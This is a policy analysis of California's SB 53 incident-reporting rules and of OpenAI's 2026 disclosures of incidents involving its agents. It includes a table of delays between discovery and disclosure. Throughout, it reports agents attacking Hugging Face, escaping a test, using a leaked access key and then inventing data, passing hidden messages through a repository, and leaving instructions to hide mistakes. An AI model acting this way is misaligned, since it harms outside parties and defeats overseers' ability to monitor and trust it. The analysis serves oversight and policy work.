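On 22 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the company wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past other organisations' security and compromise confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, with attention to models that try to evade internal controls.

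This proposal would require developers to look for incidents, not report them, so on its own it would not have made the Hugging Face attack reportable. But if developers only have to report the incidents they discover, they have an advantage in not looking, and a duty to monitor would remove it. OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning weren't running on the test in July, and a developer that never switches such monitors on will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

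In November, Newsom's expert panel recommended expanding the reporting of safety incidents and cutting the 15-day limit to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Licensed auditors would test models throughout development and give regulators their unredacted findings, UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. The audits could matter more than the shorter deadline, because an auditor with good access might notice an incident that the company's own staff had not recognised as one.

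None of this is binding without legislation, and California's lawmakers could not propose new bills until they returned on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, examines how California should carry out SB 53. The report describes a dilemma in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act before they have enough evidence, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later policy can use. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California must make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents, strengthen outside evaluation, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They count the triage of incident information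 among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years.

If SB 53 is meant to produce evidence, the Hugging Face case is an awkward start, because the law's main reporting channel did not cover one of the most informative incidents so far. Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations that send or receive reports through that channel. One works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and an adviser is now at OpenAI. These moves show how few people know the subject well, though they don't discredit the report's advice.

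LaRoche objects that the three state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer has to keep. SB 53 requires a company that publishes redacted safety documents to keep the unredacted originals for five years, but a company that destroyed an agent's logs after a routine repair might not break any rule in the reporting section. The panel's proposals would require the state to investigate after an emergency shutdown, but an incident that ended without one would presumably still need a separate rule.

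### How long it took for people to find out

The table covers OpenAI's six disclosures of 16 September 2026 and three other cases involving its agents. It shows the number of days from discovery inside the company to publication. The discovery dates for the six disclosures come from Financial Express.

| Event | First known inside OpenAI | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents working together put task files on public hosting sites | 16 April | Unknown | 16 September (153 days) |
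| Models uploaded data and an image to public sites in October and January | 25 May | Unknown | 16 September (114 days) |
| A model used a leaked access key, then invented the figures it couldn't find | 25 May | Unknown | 16 September (114 days) |
| Models exchanged messages through OpenAI's software repository | 25 May | No outside party known | 16 September (114 days) |
| Models in training left themselves instructions to hide mistakes | 9 July | No outside party known | 16 September (69 days) |
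| A research model put unrelated instructions into its task summaries | 9 August | No outside party known | 16 September (38 days) |
| Agents filled a German wiki with posts | Weeks before the press reports | Unknown | September |
| Agents targeted two Hugging Face accounts in mid-May | Unknown | Unknown | 16 September |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Recognised on 20 July | 20 July | 21 July (1 day) |

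The average delay for the six cases is 100 days. The 114-day delay for the messages in the repository is somewhat overstated, because OpenAI had already described a message board on the same service in August. In other cases, the delay is longer when measured from the event itself. The earliest upload happened in October 2025. OpenAI discovered it about seven months later and took another four months to tell anyone outside the company.

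The attack on Hugging Face became public fastest, mostly because Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. After that, OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long.

Journalists revealed two of the other cases. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then confirmed the wiki incident. Reuters also reported the targeting of the two accounts in May, citing two researchers who had reviewed the agents' activity.

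OpenAI disclosed the six September cases itself, but the dates suggest that live monitoring did not catch all of them. It discovered three on one day in May, and one of these included events from October and January, which looks like the result of somebody searching old records. Such searches find what the monitors missed, but they can't stop an upload that happened months earlier.

Part of the delay came from how OpenAI chose to publish. It had originally planned to collect cases and release them together at longer intervals, Financial Express reports. If a company publishes every six months and cases arrive evenly, they wait three months on average, even if staff finish investigating each one the day it arrives. That is close to the 100 days in the table.

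Whether such delays matter depends on who could have used the information. Nobody was much worse off for learning late that a research model had written odd instructions into 27 summaries. The delay mattered more for the instructions to hide mistakes, which appeared during the training of the GPT-5.6 series. OpenAI released those models in July, and customers had been using them for about two months when the company published the case. People who rely on a model's account of its own work would have wanted to know sooner.

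### OpenAI's disclosure policy of 16 September

OpenAI published the six cases together with the disclosure framework that lets any employee flag a suspected incident. Under the framework's three tracks, OpenAI has six business days to publish cases that are ready, 12 for those that need a minor investigation, and no fixed deadline for complex ones, which generally involve third parties.

OpenAI no longer waits until it has fully fixed a behaviour before disclosing it, and may publish an initial notice before it has finished investigating (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Each report is meant to cover what happened, whether it caused harm, how staff found it and what remains unexplained. Security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can still delay the details.

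Even the quickest of the six cases so far took 27 business days, more than twice the longer target. If the targets are counted from discovery, reports on the cases found on 25 May would have been due by 2 June on the fastest track and by 10 June on the next fastest. The later date is a day before the start of the training run in which a model read what earlier agents had left on the message board, and a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

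Publication by 10 June might not have prevented the attack, but it would have required someone to explain to the public what the agents were doing with a software repository. A security engineer might then have asked why the board was still open. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board, and could have read about it on the company's website.

However, the targets apply only to some cases. Three of the six involved an outside service or somebody else's access key, so they might have qualified for the track without a deadline. A manager who doesn't want to publish a case yet can also remove its deadline by deciding that it needs a larger investigation. Presumably one of the senior safety and alignment leaders who decide whether to investigate also assigns the track, though accounts of the policy don't specify this. These leaders may be conscientious, but they are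 also responsible for the models whose failures they would be publishing.

An employee who wants a case disclosed and is overruled can take it to senior leadership. This helps more when a middle manager is the obstacle than when leadership itself would rather wait, as Reuters reported in the wiki case. The published descriptions include no process for referring the dispute to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

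They also don't mention a record of refusals to disclose. Without one, a reader who sees ten published cases can't tell whether staff flagged 12 or 200. Every quarter, OpenAI could publish how many cases employees flagged, how many went on each track, how many it declined to disclose, and how long the oldest open case has waited. Those figures would reveal no security details, and they would show whether the slow track was being used to delay disclosure of embarrassing cases.

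OpenAI adopted the policy voluntarily, in an industry that has no common disclosure standard. It deserves credit for publishing cases that no law is known to have required it to disclose. But it can change the policy, miss a target or stop publishing, and anyone who objected could do little more than criticize it publicly.

### The complaint about missing risk assessments

SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the results of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times in 2026 by failing to do this (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

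The complaint rests on OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which says the company will give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, points out that the law lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow those rules.

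OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied, and repeated that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

Using the older framework is reasonable for some of the categories. In the Astra card, OpenAI uses it to rate the model Critical for cyberattack, which is at least as informative as a tier would be. But the older framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI reports many relevant tests, including ones in which Astra attacked targets outside its permitted scope, but doesn't combine them into a rating, so readers learn a good deal about what the model did but not how dangerous OpenAI thinks it is in this respect. The omission is especially odd because, in the same year, the company's agents broke out of a test and attacked another business.

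Under the law, OpenAI may have failed to summarise its results if it assigned the tiers but left them out, or failed to follow its framework if it never assigned them. It might still persuade a court that its other assessments are equivalent, but nobody is known to have tested the allegation in court.

The Midas Project can't itself sue over a breach of the reporting rules. SB 53 gives private parties no right to do so, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest of them, and a company might reasonably worry more about bad publicity.

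### How much more developers should have to report

The case for wider reporting is that the most useful warnings of 2026 were apparently not legally reportable in California. Other developers could have checked their own training runs for improvised message boards if they had known about OpenAI's in June. Wider reporting also has serious drawbacks, the largest of which is probably the volume of reports.

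OpenAI replayed about 54,000 internal coding tasks and found 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, a company whose agents did a million such tasks a day would have about 630 cases to report daily. No state office could investigate them all, and a report of an escaped agent could easily go unread among hundreds about deleted files. Reporting every case would just shift the triage from the company to the government, which knows less about the models.

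The volume of reports would fall sharply if the duty to report depended on which boundary the model crossed. A developer could report each case within days if a model leaves an environment meant to contain it, enters somebody else's system without permission or tampers with the records its monitors use. It could report all other incidents as counts. California already has a channel for these counts, because large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

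Legal exposure is harder to deal with, because a prompt and candid report helps whoever sues the company later. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so journalists cannot obtain them that way, but SB 53 lets the attorney general, who enforces the law, and the Office of Emergency Services pass them to other agencies. A careful lawyer will therefore advise the company to write as little as possible and to be slow to call anything an incident.

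Aviation has a partial answer to this. US pilots can generally avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA, unless it led to an accident or was a crime. A similar rule for AI developers could waive the fine for an honest report that turned out to be incomplete, or for a minor breach that the company found and disclosed itself. It shouldn't protect a company from claims by people its model has harmed, or companies could file reports just to gain immunity.

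Incident reports can also help attackers. A description of how an agent escaped may teach someone else to do the same, particularly before the flaw is fixed, and an office that collects such descriptions is an attractive target for hackers. Software companies have long handled this by first warning the people who can fix a flaw, then publishing the details once it is fixed. An AI developer could hold back the method but immediately publish the date, the type of boundary crossed and whether an outsider was affected, since these facts will rarely help an attacker. Security is therefore seldom a good reason to conceal for months that an incident happened.

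The most valuable recipient of a report is often the party whose systems or data were affected, rather than the government or the public. A company whose credentials an agent has stolen can replace them within minutes of a warning. SB 53's reporting section doesn't require a developer to give that warning, although other laws on data breaches may. A duty to tell affected parties within a day or so of suspecting that a model had reached their systems would give regulators almost no extra work. Some warnings would be mistaken, and the recipient would then spend an afternoon checking for nothing. On 19 July OpenAI's responders had an alert about unusual activity but did not yet know that Hugging Face was involved, so even this rule would have helped Hugging Face little. It could have helped much more in the wiki and access-key cases, where staff knew for weeks or months that a model had used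 something that belonged to someone else.
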